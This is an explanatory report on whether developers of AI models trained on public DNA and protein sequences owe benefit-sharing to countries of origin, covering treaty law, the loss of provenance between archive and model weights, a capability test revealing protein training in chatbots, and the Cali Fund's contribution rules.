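# Benefit-sharing obligations for AI models trained on public genetic sequence data

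## Genetic resources, sequence data and the rules on sharing benefits

Access and benefit-sharing is the rule in international environmental law that anyone who wants to use a country's genetic resources must first get permission and then share the benefits with that country. A genetic resource is biological material of actual or potential value that contains functional units of heredity, such as a seed, a soil bacterium or a tissue sample from a frog. Governments agreed the rule in 1992 with physical samples in mind. Much of biology has since moved to sequence data, the strings of letters that record the order of the building blocks in DNA, RNA and proteins. Anyone can copy sequences from free public databases, and AI developers have copied billions of them to train models of proteins and genomes. Whether the developers owe anything to the countries where the organisms lived depends partly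 on rules that diplomats have been negotiating since 2016, and partly on older treaties whose drafters did not have digital data in mind.

### The bargain of 1992

The Convention on Biological Diversity has 196 parties. The United States signed but never ratified it. Its three objectives are to conserve biodiversity, to use its components sustainably, and to share the benefits from genetic resources fairly and equitably. Many developing countries made the third objective a condition of their agreement, because they hold a large part of the world's species and had seen foreign collectors treat those species as free to take.

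Article 15 of the Convention on Biological Diversity, *Access to Genetic Resources*, sets the terms of access. States have sovereign rights over their natural resources, so national governments decide who may have access. Unless the government has waived the requirement, a user needs its prior informed consent, which is permission given before access and with knowledge of what the user intends. Access is then subject to mutually agreed terms, in practice a contract between provider and user. In exchange, governments agree to try to make access easier for environmentally sound uses. Only the country of origin, or a country that acquired the resource in accordance with the Convention, counts as a provider.

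Suppose a company wants to test the bark of a forest shrub against malaria. It asks permission from the government of the country where the shrub grows. The government consents, perhaps after asking the community on whose land the shrub grows, and the two sides sign a contract that provides a fee now, training for two local botanists, and a small royalty if a medicine reaches the market. Twelve years later, the company sells a drug that its chemists developed from a compound in the bark, and it owes the royalty. This arrangement depends on the government negotiating before the bark leaves the country, while it still controls something the company cannot get elsewhere.

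Article 15 of the Convention places the duty to share benefits on governments, which must pass laws or take other measures "with the aim of" fair and equitable sharing. Companies have no direct obligations under the Convention and owe only what a national law or a contract requires.

### What the Nagoya Protocol added

The Nagoya Protocol, a supplementary treaty adopted in 2010 that took effect on 12 October 2014, made the bargain more precise and somewhat easier to enforce. It had 133 parties by March 2022.

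The Protocol first dealt with a gap that the bark example shows. The company's chemists worked on a compound and may never have looked at the shrub's genes, so on one reading of the Convention they used a biological resource but not a genetic one. Akpoviri, Baharum and Zainol (2023), in *Digital Sequence Information and the Access and Benefit-Sharing Obligation*, illustrate the distinction with a yam, which is only a biological resource when somebody eats it but a genetic resource when somebody breeds from it. On that reading, a good deal of drug development would fall outside the benefit-sharing rules. The Protocol, however, defines "utilization" as research and development on the "genetic and/or biochemical composition" of genetic resources, which clearly covers the chemists' work.

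The Protocol also requires governments to ensure that people who use genetic resources on their territory obtained them in compliance with the provider country's law, and to cooperate with that country over violations. This help matters a lot to provider governments because they have little power over laboratories abroad.

Governments still disagree about whether the Protocol covers samples collected before October 2014 but used today. Provider countries want it to cover them, and user countries say that it does not. Akpoviri and colleagues side with the providers. They reason that treaty law bars applying a treaty to situations that ended before it took effect, whereas using samples without sharing benefits is a continuing situation. If the user countries are right, sequences from those older samples also fall outside the Protocol, regardless of whether it covers sequence data in general.

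### Sequences without samples

Sequencing an organism means reading the order of the units in its DNA and storing the result as text. According to Akpoviri and colleagues, the Human Genome Project spent roughly $450 million on sequencing. By 2015, the cost of a human genome had dropped below $1,500. As prices fell, scientists deposited their results in public archives, partly because many journals and research funders expect it. The dominant archives are GenBank in the United States, the archive of the European Bioinformatics Institute and the DNA Data Bank of Japan, which together form the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration (INSDC). They exchange their records, so a sequence submitted to one appears in the others, and anyone may download it free of charge.

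A biological model is an AI model that has learned from DNA, RNA or protein data which sequence patterns tend to occur in living things. People can use it to predict a protein's shape or the effect of a mutation, and biological design models can also generate sequences not found in any known organism. The model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, store what it has learned, and it can run without the original sequences.

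The 1992 bargain has very little effect on someone who downloads a sequence. The government has no physical sample to withhold and no application to refuse. Usually there is no contract either, because the person who downloads a sequence is seldom the person who collected the organism. The collector may well have signed an agreement with the provider country, but once the sequence is public, anyone can build a product on it without having agreed to anything. *Digital sequence information* (Meshaka, 2026), written for Inf'OGM, a French publication critical of patents on living things, gives the example of an Ebola antibody whose developers worked from the virus's genetic sequence in GenBank and needed no physical sample from the country of origin.

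Scientists who had worked under the Nagoya system objected early to the obvious remedy of requiring a permit for each sequence, as for each sample. *Navigating COP16's digital sequence information outcomes* (Muñoz-García, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the reasons. Permits often take months, a single analysis may draw on thousands or millions of sequences, and the databases have millions of users. These scientists have an interest in keeping the databases open, but the numbers strongly support their objection. Meshaka, who has no sympathy for industry, also concludes that a system of deals between one provider and one user cannot work for sequence data.

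It is less clear how much provider countries lose through the databases. Meshaka writes that the global South supplies most of the physical resources behind the data. Muñoz-García and colleagues state that most sequences in the databases come from resources that no access law regulates, for instance because the country grants free access. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless many southern countries allow free access. If they do, those countries lose little through the databases that their own laws would have let them charge for.

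### Did the treaties already cover sequence data?

Governments openly disagreed at the Convention's 2018 conference about whether the rules on access and benefit-sharing covered sequence data. The African Group, the Like-Minded Megadiverse Countries (a bloc of states with exceptionally rich wildlife) and the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity insisted that they already did. Japan and Switzerland argued that the rules covered only tangible genetic resources.

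The narrow reading starts from the Convention's definitions, which define genetic resources as genetic material, and genetic material as "material" that contains "functional units of heredity". A text file is not material in any ordinary sense and cannot pass anything on to offspring. Some scholars go further and point to the negotiations of 1989 to 1992, when delegates had protein-coding genes in mind. On their account, the many stretches of DNA that code for no protein would fall outside the definition even if information could count as material. According to Meshaka, industry argues that a company working from sequence data makes no direct use of a physical resource and so should owe nothing.

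New Zealand, South Korea, the European Union and the World Health Organization made a different argument, based more on policy than on law. They said free databases are themselves an important way of sharing benefits, since researchers everywhere can use them. That is true, but free access is worth most to countries with the computers and trained staff to exploit the data, and those are mostly not the countries asking for a share.

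Akpoviri and colleagues, who work at a Malaysian university, make the legal case for the wide reading. Their main argument is that international courts have read generic scientific terms in long-lived treaties in the light of later knowledge, so the meaning of "genetic resources" should keep up with a science that can now extract the useful part of an organism as information. In biotechnology, they argue, the value always lay in the information rather than in the physical leaf or microbe. They add that "functional units of heredity" cannot mean protein-coding genes alone, because stretches such as promoters, which help to switch genes on, are functional but code for no protein. They also rely on the Protocol's definition of a "derivative", which need not contain functional units of heredity. This argument is weaker than the others, since the Protocol defines a derivative as a naturally occurring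 biochemical compound, which is still a physical thing.

The wide reading is better supported by the Protocol's provisions on benefits than by its definition of a genetic resource. Sequencing a sample is research on its genetic composition, which counts as utilization under the Protocol, and the obligation to share benefits extends to later applications and commercialization. A provider country can therefore argue that a drug designed from a downloaded sequence is a later benefit of the original sequencing, without claiming that the file itself is a genetic resource. But this argument does not establish who must share the benefits. Sharing has to take place on mutually agreed terms, and the person who downloaded the file never agreed to any. Even if the provider countries had won the legal argument completely, they would still have needed a new way to collect.

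Akpoviri and colleagues make an exception for entirely new sequences, designed by people or machines, that do not derive from a natural organism. They see no duty to share benefits from these under the Convention. They had synthetic biology in mind when they wrote this in 2023, and noted that most of its practitioners still worked from natural sequences. Biological design models are hard to classify under this exception because their output may be new, but everything they learned came from natural organisms.

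### What "digital sequence information" means

Negotiators call the subject "digital sequence information on genetic resources", or DSI. The term entered the Convention's decisions in December 2016 as a placeholder and is still in use, though the parties have never defined it. Other bodies use different names for roughly the same thing, including "genetic sequence data" and "resources in silico".

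Some of the trouble comes from the wording. "Data" usually means the bare string of letters, whereas "information" suggests interpretation, such as marking where a gene begins and what it does. In 2018 an expert group listed nine kinds of content that might qualify, including raw sequence reads and data on gene expression, the shape and behaviour of organisms, and ecological relationships. The experts did not agree on the list, and the Parties did not adopt it. A study commissioned by the Convention's secretariat then narrowed the choice to four possible scopes, each containing the one before.

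| Candidate scope | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Narrow | DNA and RNA sequences |
| Intermediate | DNA and RNA, plus protein sequences |
| Wider intermediate | All of these, plus metabolites, the substances that cells make, such as lipids and antibiotics |
| Broad | All of these, plus associated traditional knowledge, ecological interactions and similar information |

In March 2020 the expert group considered that the first three could count as DSI. It classed traditional knowledge and the rest of the broad scope separately as "associated information".

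The choice of scope matters for AI because many biological models learn from protein sequences alone. Under the narrow scope, such a model would contain no DSI. Its developer might still have obligations, because most protein sequences in public databases are computer translations of DNA records, and a provider country could call training on them an indirect use of the DNA. The intermediate scope covers protein sequences directly. Muñoz-García and colleagues describe the common understanding as DNA and RNA sequences and "potentially" proteins, metabolites and biological structures, which leaves the status of protein models uncertain. The Convention does not cover human genetic resources, so human sequences in a training set raise no claim under it.

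Akpoviri and colleagues point out that the further information is from DNA, the harder it is to trace back to an organism and a place. This was a good reason to prefer a narrow scope while payment depended on tracing, but it has been much weaker since 2022, when the Parties chose a system that does not trace anything.

### From Cancún to Yerevan

The Convention's member governments take decisions by consensus at the Conference of the Parties, or COP. They first took up sequence data in Cancún in December 2016 and appointed the expert group to study it. The group was divided, and in 2018 the governments, meeting in Sharm el-Sheikh, commissioned further studies. In Montreal in December 2022 they adopted decision 15/9, which established a multilateral mechanism, with a global fund, for sharing benefits from sequence data. In Cali on 1 November 2024 they adopted decision 16/2, which set the working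 rules. Non-commercial users need not pay, and larger companies in sectors that benefit from sequence data should contribute to the fund, now called the Cali Fund. It opened in February 2025. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reported that the fund was still nearly empty when the governments met again in Yerevan in October 2026. The conference president's draft decision at that meeting was largely about refining the mechanism.

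Decision 15/9 was the turning point because it separated access from benefit-sharing. Under the multilateral approach, anyone may still download sequences without a permit, and the duty to contribute depends on the kind of user, regardless of which sequences they use or where those sequences came from. The Parties also set criteria for the solution, which should be practical and effective, generate more benefits than costs, give providers and users legal certainty, avoid hindering research and innovation, fit with open access to data, and take account of the rights of indigenous peoples and local communities. The benefits should go above all to the conservation and sustainable use of biodiversity. Negotiators still refer to these criteria. The president's draft in Yerevan, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, invites the committee that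 oversees the mechanism to consider the criteria when designing the certificate for companies that pay.

Provider countries lost bargaining power in this exchange, because they could refuse access to physical material such as bark but cannot refuse a download. A community also has no opportunity to object to the use of a sequence from its land. The CBD Alliance, a network of civil society groups, made this complaint in its closing statement at the Yerevan meeting, published by Forest & Finance as *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026). It warned that the mechanism must not become another route for commercialising the South's genetic resources without prior informed consent. Scientists reply that consent for each sequence was never workable. That may be so, and it explains the system's design, but communities still get nothing in place of a veto except a share of whatever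 money arrives.

COP decisions do not bind governments as a treaty does, and they bind companies even less. Muñoz-García and colleagues call them "soft law", but add that such decisions can lead to binding rules, as the voluntary Bonn Guidelines of 2002 did when they laid the groundwork for the Nagoya Protocol. In February 2025 the Protocol's parties only took note of decision 16/2, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2025), and left the Protocol unchanged. The Yerevan draft repeats that the mechanism is "without prejudice to" national access and benefit-sharing measures and existing contracts. A country whose own law covers sequence data can therefore still demand a share directly from a company, however much the company has paid into the fund.

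## How public sequences become a model, and what happens to the record of their origin

In 2022, governments chose a benefit-sharing mechanism that does not require tracing sequences to their country of origin, which AI developers could seldom have done. The country of origin usually drops out of the data long before a developer finishes a model, and some of the loss happens before any developer is involved. Suppose microbiologists at a Malaysian university collect mud from a mangrove swamp and find that a bacterium in it makes an enzyme that breaks down oil in salt water.

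### From the swamp to the archive

Knowledge of a swamp mud sample's origin is most complete on the day of collection, when the team has a permit, a position on a map and a labelled tube. Because most microbes will not grow in a dish, the team extracts all the DNA in the mud together, a method called metagenomics. A sequencing machine turns the DNA into millions of short stretches of text. Software joins the overlapping stretches into longer pieces and marks where genes probably begin and end. At this stage, the number on the tube still links all of the data to the swamp.

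To publish, the team deposits the sequences in an INSDC archive and receives accession numbers, which others can use to find and cite them. The submission form has a country field, which the archives define as the "locality of isolation of the sequenced sample", so the correct entry is Malaysia even if a German laboratory did the sequencing. The field records only a place, so a later user cannot learn from it whether Malaysia gave consent or the terms of the contract with the collectors.

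Most entries list no country. *Myth-busting the provider-user relationship for digital sequence information* (Scholz, Lange and colleagues, 2021) found one on 17.8 million sequences, or 14.6% of the archive release it examined, which implies a total of about 122 million. An earlier study for the Convention, using data from April 2019, found 16%. Some of the missing countries are legitimate omissions. Human sequences seldom carry a country, and large deposits of them would lower the share even if record-keeping had not worsened, although Scholz and colleagues did not check whether that had happened. Their count also left out the Sequence Read Archive, where laboratories deposit raw output such as the mangrove team's short stretches. In 2021 the archives announced that they would require provenance information, which should improve new entries but can do little for old ones.

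Roughly half of the labelled sequences came from the United States, China, Canada and Japan, with India and Brazil in the next group. Meshaka holds that the data came mostly from the global South, while Muñoz-García and colleagues hold that it came mostly from resources outside any access law. The labelled records fit the second account better, particularly because the United States, one of the largest suppliers, never ratified the Convention. But about six in seven entries had no label, and nobody knows whether they follow the same pattern.

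To find the users, Scholz and colleagues searched open-access papers for the accession numbers of the labelled sequences and took the first author's location as the place of use. They found 117,483 papers. Authors in developing countries were the main users of sequences from developing countries, and authors in Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa were the main users of sequences from those five. Authors in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were the largest group of users only for OECD data. These results contradict the usual picture, in which southern countries provide the data and northern countries use it. Scientists in 59 countries had used Malaysian sequences, and Malaysian scientists had used sequences from 68 countries. Scholz and colleagues conclude that a duty attached to each sequence would fall hardest on researchers in poorer countries, who are the main users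 of the data it would cover.

The study is good evidence about academic biology but weak evidence about AI, because AI developers copy whole collections and cite only the collection, if they cite anything. Millions of sequences can therefore go into a model without any accession number appearing in a paper. The method also could not separate commercial from non-commercial use and did not cover patents. Some of the researchers work for institutions that run sequence archives or culture collections, and their recommendation to preserve open access suits their employers, though they also published the data behind it.

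### From the archive to a training set

Software next translates the mangrove enzyme's gene into a protein sequence, at three DNA letters per amino acid, and the result goes into a protein collection. The large collections include UniProt and its grouped version UniRef; MGnify, which the European Bioinformatics Institute runs for environmental samples; and those of the US Joint Genome Institute (JGI), including IMG. A protein entry usually includes the accession number of the DNA behind it. The entry no longer shows the country, but a patient reader can follow the number back to the DNA record and look for it there.

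Developers then merge several collections. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, introduced its DNA model Evo 2 in *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025). The institute reports training it on over 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA and RNA, from more than 128,000 whole genomes and from metagenomic samples. Arc Institute's *OpenGenome2*, a description that a contributor added to the training set's page, divides the genomes into 113,379 from bacteria and archaea (single-celled organisms without a cell nucleus) and 15,032 from organisms with nuclei, such as animals, plants and fungi. Both this description and Arc Institute's main page for the set give its size as 8.8 trillion letters. The 9.3 trillion figure probably counts letters processed in training, some more than once.

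The largest numbers for proteins come from Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, which states that its model ESMC learned from approximately 2.8 billion sequences (Biohub, 2026). Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* gives a slightly lower total of about 2.5 billion, made up of 83 million groups of similar proteins from UniRef, 372 million from MGnify and 2 billion from JGI. Others have assembled comparable collections that anyone can train on. *The OMG dataset*, for example, merges IMG and MGnify after filtering out poor-quality data and duplicates. Training sets have grown quickly. Evo 2's, for example, is about 30 times as large as the one that *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes for Evo 1.5, a slightly older relative.

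| Training set | Size | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 1.5 | About 300 billion DNA letters | Genome Taxonomy Database; JGI's virus and plasmid collections |
| Evo 2 | 8.8 trillion DNA and RNA letters | The same, plus metagenomes, and animal, plant and fungal genomes from US and European databases |
| OMG | 3.1 trillion DNA letters, 3.3 billion protein sequences | IMG and MGnify |
| ESMC | About 2.8 billion protein sequences | UniRef, MGnify and JGI |

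These are a few of the larger examples among many. *Biological AI models* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, draws on a dataset of 480 such models to examine their capabilities, infrastructure needs and readiness for practical use.

Before training, developers thin out near-duplicate sequences. Laboratories have sequenced some gut bacteria thousands of times, and a model trained on every copy would learn a lot about those bacteria and little about anything else. Biohub groups proteins at 70% identity, meaning that about 70 of every 100 matched positions hold the same amino acid. If the mangrove enzyme matches an enzyme from a Norwegian fjord at 84 positions in 100, the two fall into one group. Developers commonly train on only one member of each group, which in this case may be the Norwegian enzyme. Malaysia's sequence would then be in the source data, but the model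 would never process it. UniRef lists the members of its groups, so someone could still establish that the enzyme was there, but a training file with only the chosen sequences would not show it.

Developers also decide how often the model draws on each source. Metagenomic data made up 64% of the mix in the first million steps of ESMC's training and 37.5% in the last 500,000. In Evo 2's first phase, metagenomic DNA was 46% of the available letters but had a weight of only 24% in what the model processed. The number of sequences a country supplied is therefore a poor guide to how much they affected the model.

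A training file usually has no field for the country of origin. According to the contributor's description of OpenGenome2, each record has a single field containing the raw sequence. For the later phase of training, Arc Institute added tags that give an organism's place in the tree of life, so that Evo 2 could learn which species a stretch of DNA belongs to. Its developers considered that useful and had no comparable reason to add the place of collection.

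When public sequences are used to build a model, their licences are better recorded than their countries of origin. Biohub's *ESM Atlas*, a public dataset that applies ESMC to 6.8 billion proteins, lists thirteen source collections and their licences, but no countries. Several of the licences require users to credit the organisation that compiled the database. Most of the 6.8 billion are metagenomic sequences, which, as Scientific American notes, AlphaFold's public database of predicted structures does not include. For the mangrove team, this means that an enzyme nobody had studied may now have an entry in the Atlas, with the features that ESMC associates with it, which any company may use under an open licence.

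Publishing the training set makes it possible to check whether a particular sequence was included. Arc has released all of OpenGenome2, so a Malaysian official with a copy of a local genome can search the files for it. A match would show that the genome was in the training set, but not how it affected the model. If a company keeps its training set private, the official cannot do this search.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, leaves a fuller record of the public sequences it uses. It learned mainly from experimentally determined structures in the Protein Data Bank. For each prediction, it searches sequence collections such as UniRef and MGnify for relatives of the protein and uses the pattern of differences among them. A user can list those relatives, look up their accession numbers and find the country of each where one is recorded. ESMFold2, the structure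 predictor that Biohub built on ESMC, can skip the search because ESMC's weights already hold much of the information the relatives would provide. Biohub reports that, without the search, ESMFold2 predicts how antibodies attach to their targets more successfully than AlphaFold 3. If other developers also drop the search, users of their models will have no list of relatives to trace.

Some training data has no country of origin because it comes from no organism. Microsoft, for example, combined GigaRef, a very large collection of natural proteins, with BackboneRef, a set of synthetic ones. However, programs that generate synthetic proteins have generally learned from natural ones, so natural sequences still contribute indirectly, through the earlier model.

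### What training keeps

Training turns the collection into weights through a long series of predictions. ESMC fills in letters that have been blanked out of a protein sequence. Biohub illustrates this with a sequence that begins "MSK_EEL_TG", the start of the protein that makes a certain jellyfish glow green. Evo 2 predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence from the letters before it. In both cases the model assigns a probability *p* to the correct letter, and its error is −ln *p*. A probability of 0.10 for the right amino acid gives an error of 2.30, while a probability of 0.50 gives 0.69. The training program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and goes on to the next batch of sequences.

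The largest version of ESMC has 6 billion weights and processed 6.2 trillion amino acids in training, about a thousand for each weight. It cannot keep a copy of everything, so it does better by storing what many sequences have in common. Suppose that one position in the mangrove enzyme's family nearly always holds the amino acid histidine, because bacteria with anything else there could not make a working enzyme and died out. Training on hundreds of sequences moves the weights toward that rule, and the Malaysian sequence moves them in the same direction. Afterwards, nobody can find a part of the model that came from Malaysia. The place of collection was not in the training text, so it had no influence on the weights.

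### Tracing an output back

A company that wants a better oil-eating enzyme can now use a biological design model to generate several thousand candidates, order DNA for the most promising, test them in a laboratory, improve the best one and sell it. The company's records will list the model, the settings and the tests, but not the countries that the model's training sequences came from.

Searching the databases for a product's closest natural relative can help trace its source when the product is very like a known protein, but often it is not. Biohub used ESMFold2 to design proteins that attach to five targets in cancer and immunology, and between 36% and 88% of the compact designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target. Biohub says the successful ones have minimal similarity to sequences in public databases. ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, produced a fluorescent protein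 that matches its nearest known relative at only 58% of positions, according to the Russian news report *Claude and ChatGPT Have Only Just Begun to Work with Proteins* (Gubailovsky, 2026). Even a close match would prove little, because the model may not have learned from the nearest sequence.

A source is better defined counterfactually, as a training sequence without which the output would have been different. Developers could test this by retraining the model without the sequence. Removing one protein among billions would almost never change the output noticeably, because the model can learn the same pattern from related proteins. If developers tested every member of a protein family this way, each would appear to have contributed nothing, although the model would have known nothing of the family if all of them had been left out.

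Retraining billions of times is out of the question, so researchers in training-data attribution estimate the effect mathematically. The best-known tool is the influence function:

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

θ stands for the trained weights, *z* for one training sequence and *L*(*z*, θ) for the model's error on it. The quantity to explain is *f*, for example the log-probability that the model assigns to the new enzyme. The gradients (∇) are the rates at which *f* and the error change with each weight, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. The result estimates how much *f* would change if *z* counted for slightly more in training. With 6 billion weights, *H* would have 36 quintillion entries, so researchers approximate it and usually narrow the training set to a shortlist first. They have estimated influences this way in language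 models with tens of billions of weights, and have generally found the influence spread over many examples.

For biological models, the method might show which large groups of sequences mattered more, such as whether an enzyme design depended more on marine bacteria than on plants. It is much less suited to settling what a company owes to whom. The formula describes small changes around the finished weights, whereas a benefit-sharing claim concerns the whole contribution of a country's sequences, and at this scale nobody can check the estimates by retraining. The method also requires the weights and the training data, which only the developer has if the model is closed. It doesn't account for changes that a laboratory makes to the enzyme after the model has proposed it.

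Even perfect attribution would often fail to identify a country, because many archive entries have no country label. If the hundred most influential entries were labeled at the rate that Scholz and colleagues found, only about fifteen would lead to a country. Missing labels also undermine the more practical experiment of comparing two small models, one trained with a country's sequences and one without, because whoever runs it has to know which sequences to remove.

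### A test of general-purpose models

The developers of Evo 2 and ESMC describe their training data openly. Outsiders know far less about the training data of general-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (November 2026), Xinming Tu looked for protein sequences in that data by testing what the models could do. Tu works at the Californian company Phylo, according to Gubailovsky, and did part of the work with the computational biologist Leo Tianlai Chen.

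Well-known proteins are useless for this purpose because models may have learned them from papers alone. Many papers print the sequence of the jellyfish protein, for example, so most leading models can recite it. Tu therefore chose 668 proteins from bacteria and archaea, in 167 families of unknown function. No family had a solved structure or more than three papers about it, and no protein had a close relative in UniProt (90% identity or more). Tu cut each protein at five points, gave the model everything before each cut and asked for the next ten amino acids, but scored only the first.

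The control was a copy of each protein with its letters shuffled. Blind guessing among twenty amino acids is right 5% of the time, and a model can do somewhat better by favouring common ones. Shuffling preserves that advantage but destroys the order, so the gap between the real and shuffled scores measures knowledge of the sequence itself. Toolome's *LLM-bioseq-probe*, an entry in a directory of AI tools for biology, gives the total as 6,680 questions, including the controls.

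Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, named the correct amino acid in 54% of its attempts on real proteins but only 9% on the shuffled copies, a gap of 45.1 percentage points. The gap was 27.4 points for Claude Opus 5.5, 8.9 for Opus 4.7, where the ability first appeared, and 0.9 for Opus 4.6. None of the fourteen models from OpenAI, Google and the makers of open-weight models exceeded 2.9 points. The fairest comparison was with specialised protein models that predict from left to right, of which ProGen3-3B scored 32.5 and ProtGPT3-10B scored 27.7. The test puts ESM-type models at a disadvantage because they normally use the amino acids on both sides of a missing one. ESM-2 scored 7.0 with only the preceding amino acids and 34.6 with those on both sides.

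Tu offers more evidence that the knowledge came from sequences rather than from writing about them. The latest Claude models did better on larger protein families, as specialised protein models do, and could predict even families with no papers. They also succeeded on 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training data ended, and that had no earlier relative at 50% identity or more. The models cannot have memorised those proteins, so they must have learned patterns that many proteins share, which is also why nobody can trace an output to a few sequences.

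The test strongly suggests that recent Claude models learned from a large body of protein sequences. The amount is less certain because, although Opus 5.5 matches ProtGPT3-10B, a general-purpose model may be much bigger and might reach the same score with fewer sequences. The test also cannot identify the database, or distinguish public sequences from licensed ones or from proteins that another model generated. It covers only bacteria and archaea, so it gives no information about plant or animal proteins. The other models' low scores show that they did not learn enough to predict these proteins, but their developers may still have used some sequences in training.

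Whether a company such as Anthropic should pay for this use is a legal question. Provider countries now have an inexpensive test that does not require the developer's cooperation, because the code, the test proteins and all the models' replies are public. A government could put the same questions to each new model as it comes out. A high score would be good evidence that the model had learned from protein sequences, but not that any of those sequences came from the government's own territory.

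## What the Cali Fund asks companies to pay, and what they have paid

Nobody can work out how much any one country contributed to a model trained on billions of sequences. Decision 16/2, which the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted in Cali in 2024, avoids this problem by basing company contributions on whether a company uses sequence data in its business and how big it is. The payment rules fill only a few paragraphs of an annex, and most disputes since then concern points they leave open.

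### The data and the companies covered

The multilateral mechanism covers sequence data that are public in compliance with national law. It excludes data from an organism that a provider country released under a contract, unless the contract allows free publication. It also excludes data that another benefit-sharing treaty already covers, unless the members of that treaty choose to use the mechanism.

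If Malaysia had let the microbiologists collect their mud on condition that the sequences stay private, and one of them had uploaded the sequences anyway, the mangrove enzyme's sequence would be in the archive but the mechanism would not cover it. Archive entries do not show contract terms, so a company that downloads billions of sequences cannot tell which ones its payment covers.

Contributions should come from users in sectors that benefit "directly or indirectly" from sequence data in their commercial activities. Decision 16/2 gives an indicative list of seven sectors: pharmaceuticals; food and health supplements; cosmetics; animal and plant breeding; biotechnology; laboratory equipment for sequencing; and information, scientific and technical services related to sequence data, expressly including artificial intelligence. A company in one of these sectors owes nothing if it makes no direct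 or indirect use of sequence data, but governments did not define direct or indirect use. They do not expect money from public databases or public research and academic institutions.

Companies also have to exceed at least two of three size thresholds, averaged over the preceding three years: $20 million in total assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. In the London School of Economics working paper *From global biodiversity commitments to local action*, Makowska-Curran (2026) counted 21,690 companies in 100 countries that meet this size requirement.

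The test applies to "entities", and the decision does not specify whether that means a whole corporate group or each company within it. For example, a chemicals group with $2 billion in revenue might own a plant-breeding subsidiary with assets of $18 million, sales of $45 million and a profit of $4 million. On its own, the subsidiary would fall below every threshold and owe nothing. If the group is the entity, it would owe about $2 million on the revenue basis. Covington's *The Cali Fund and Why Legal Certainty Matters for Life Sciences R&D* (2025), a law firm's explainer, describes the rates as shares of global profit and global revenue, which suggests the whole group. Makowska-Curran counts each subsidiary separately, expecting groups to limit payment to the parts closest to the data.

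### One per cent of profit or 0.1 per cent of revenue

A company that passes the size test should contribute 1% of its profits or 0.1% of its revenue each year. Governments called this an "indicative rate", meaning a guide figure they could change later. Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows these talks on behalf of developing countries, noted in November 2024 that the next conference could set different rates for different tiers of companies.

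The word "or" does a lot of work in this rule. The decision does not specify whether the company chooses the basis, whether the lower or the higher figure applies, or whether a company may switch from one year to the next. It also leaves open whether profit means profit before or after tax. Makowska-Curran assumes that companies will pay the lower figure and uses profit after tax:

payment = min(0.001 × *R*, 0.01 × max(0, *P*))

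*R* is revenue and *P* is profit. The two bases give the same payment when profit is 10% of revenue. Below that margin, a company pays based on profit. Above it, a company pays based on revenue, so two companies with the same revenue pay the same amount even if one has a margin of 11% and the other 50%.

The three invented companies below show how much depends on the choice. For simplicity, each has the same figures every year.

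| Company | Assets | Sales | Profit or loss | Size test | 1% of profit | 0.1% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-design start-up | $300 million | $8 million | −$60 million | Fails | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Loss-making biotechnology firm | $900 million | $400 million | −$120 million | Passes | $0 | $400,000 |
| Large drug company | $80 billion | $50 billion | $10 billion | Passes | $100 million | $50 million |

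The start-up has raised a lot of money and may have trained its model on billions of public sequences, but it exceeds only the threshold for assets. It therefore owes nothing, however heavily it uses the data. A single year of high sales can change that. If its sales were $4 million, $6 million and then $170 million because a drug company bought a licence, its three-year average would be $60 million, which exceeds the sales threshold too. It would then owe $170,000 on the revenue basis, or nothing on the profit basis if it was still losing money.

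The biotechnology firm meets the asset and sales thresholds. If companies may pay the lower of the two figures, it owes nothing, because it has no profit to take 1% of. But only companies that contribute receive the certificate, so the firm would not get one even though it calculated its payment correctly. To get one, it would have to use the less favourable basis and pay $400,000.

The two readings differ by $50 million a year for the drug company. The lower figure also stays the same when its profits fall, as long as they remain above $5 billion. Makowska-Curran found that most eligible pharmaceutical firms are in this position and would pay on revenue regardless of changes in their profits. In most other sectors, payments would follow profits. When the paper compared its three-year window with 2023 alone, 17% of all eligible firms moved between paying on revenue, paying on profit and not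 paying at all.

A rule based only on revenue would give the fund a steadier income and settle the argument about the word "or", but it would be hard on businesses with thin margins. For a seed company that keeps 2% of its sales as profit, 0.1% of revenue is 5% of profit.

### An expectation that no law enforces

Throughout these paragraphs, governments wrote that companies "should" contribute. Drafters of international texts normally use "shall" for obligations and "should" for recommendations. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024), which reports on UN environmental talks, also noted that the decision has non-binding elements and that the basis for payment is only indicative. The fund cannot send a company an enforceable bill or take it to court.

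Companies are expected to pay into the Cali Fund, but only a national government could legally require them to. Decision 16/2 "invites" governments to take administrative, policy or legislative measures to "incentivize" payment by companies in their jurisdiction. A government could, for example, require a Cali Fund certificate from companies that apply for public research grants, or let companies set their payments against tax. It could also pass a law that makes payment compulsory, although the decision does not go as far as asking for one.

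The invitation extends to countries outside the Convention, chiefly the United States, where the largest AI developers have their headquarters. An American company that uses sequence data should contribute on the same terms as any other user.

No government has accepted the invitation. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) reports that Pakhi Das, a policy adviser at the environmental group Plant-for-the-Planet, told the news agency AFP in October 2026 that no country had a law encouraging contributions or was discussing one.

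### What a payment buys

A company that pays gets a receipt, which proves only that the money arrived. If it pays in line with the rules, it should also get a Cali Fund certificate for that year. Under the mechanism, a company with a certificate is considered to have shared its monetary benefits fairly and is not expected to pay more for that year.

Because the sequences are free to everyone, a company that pays receives only the certificate and goodwill, so the certificate's legal value matters a great deal.

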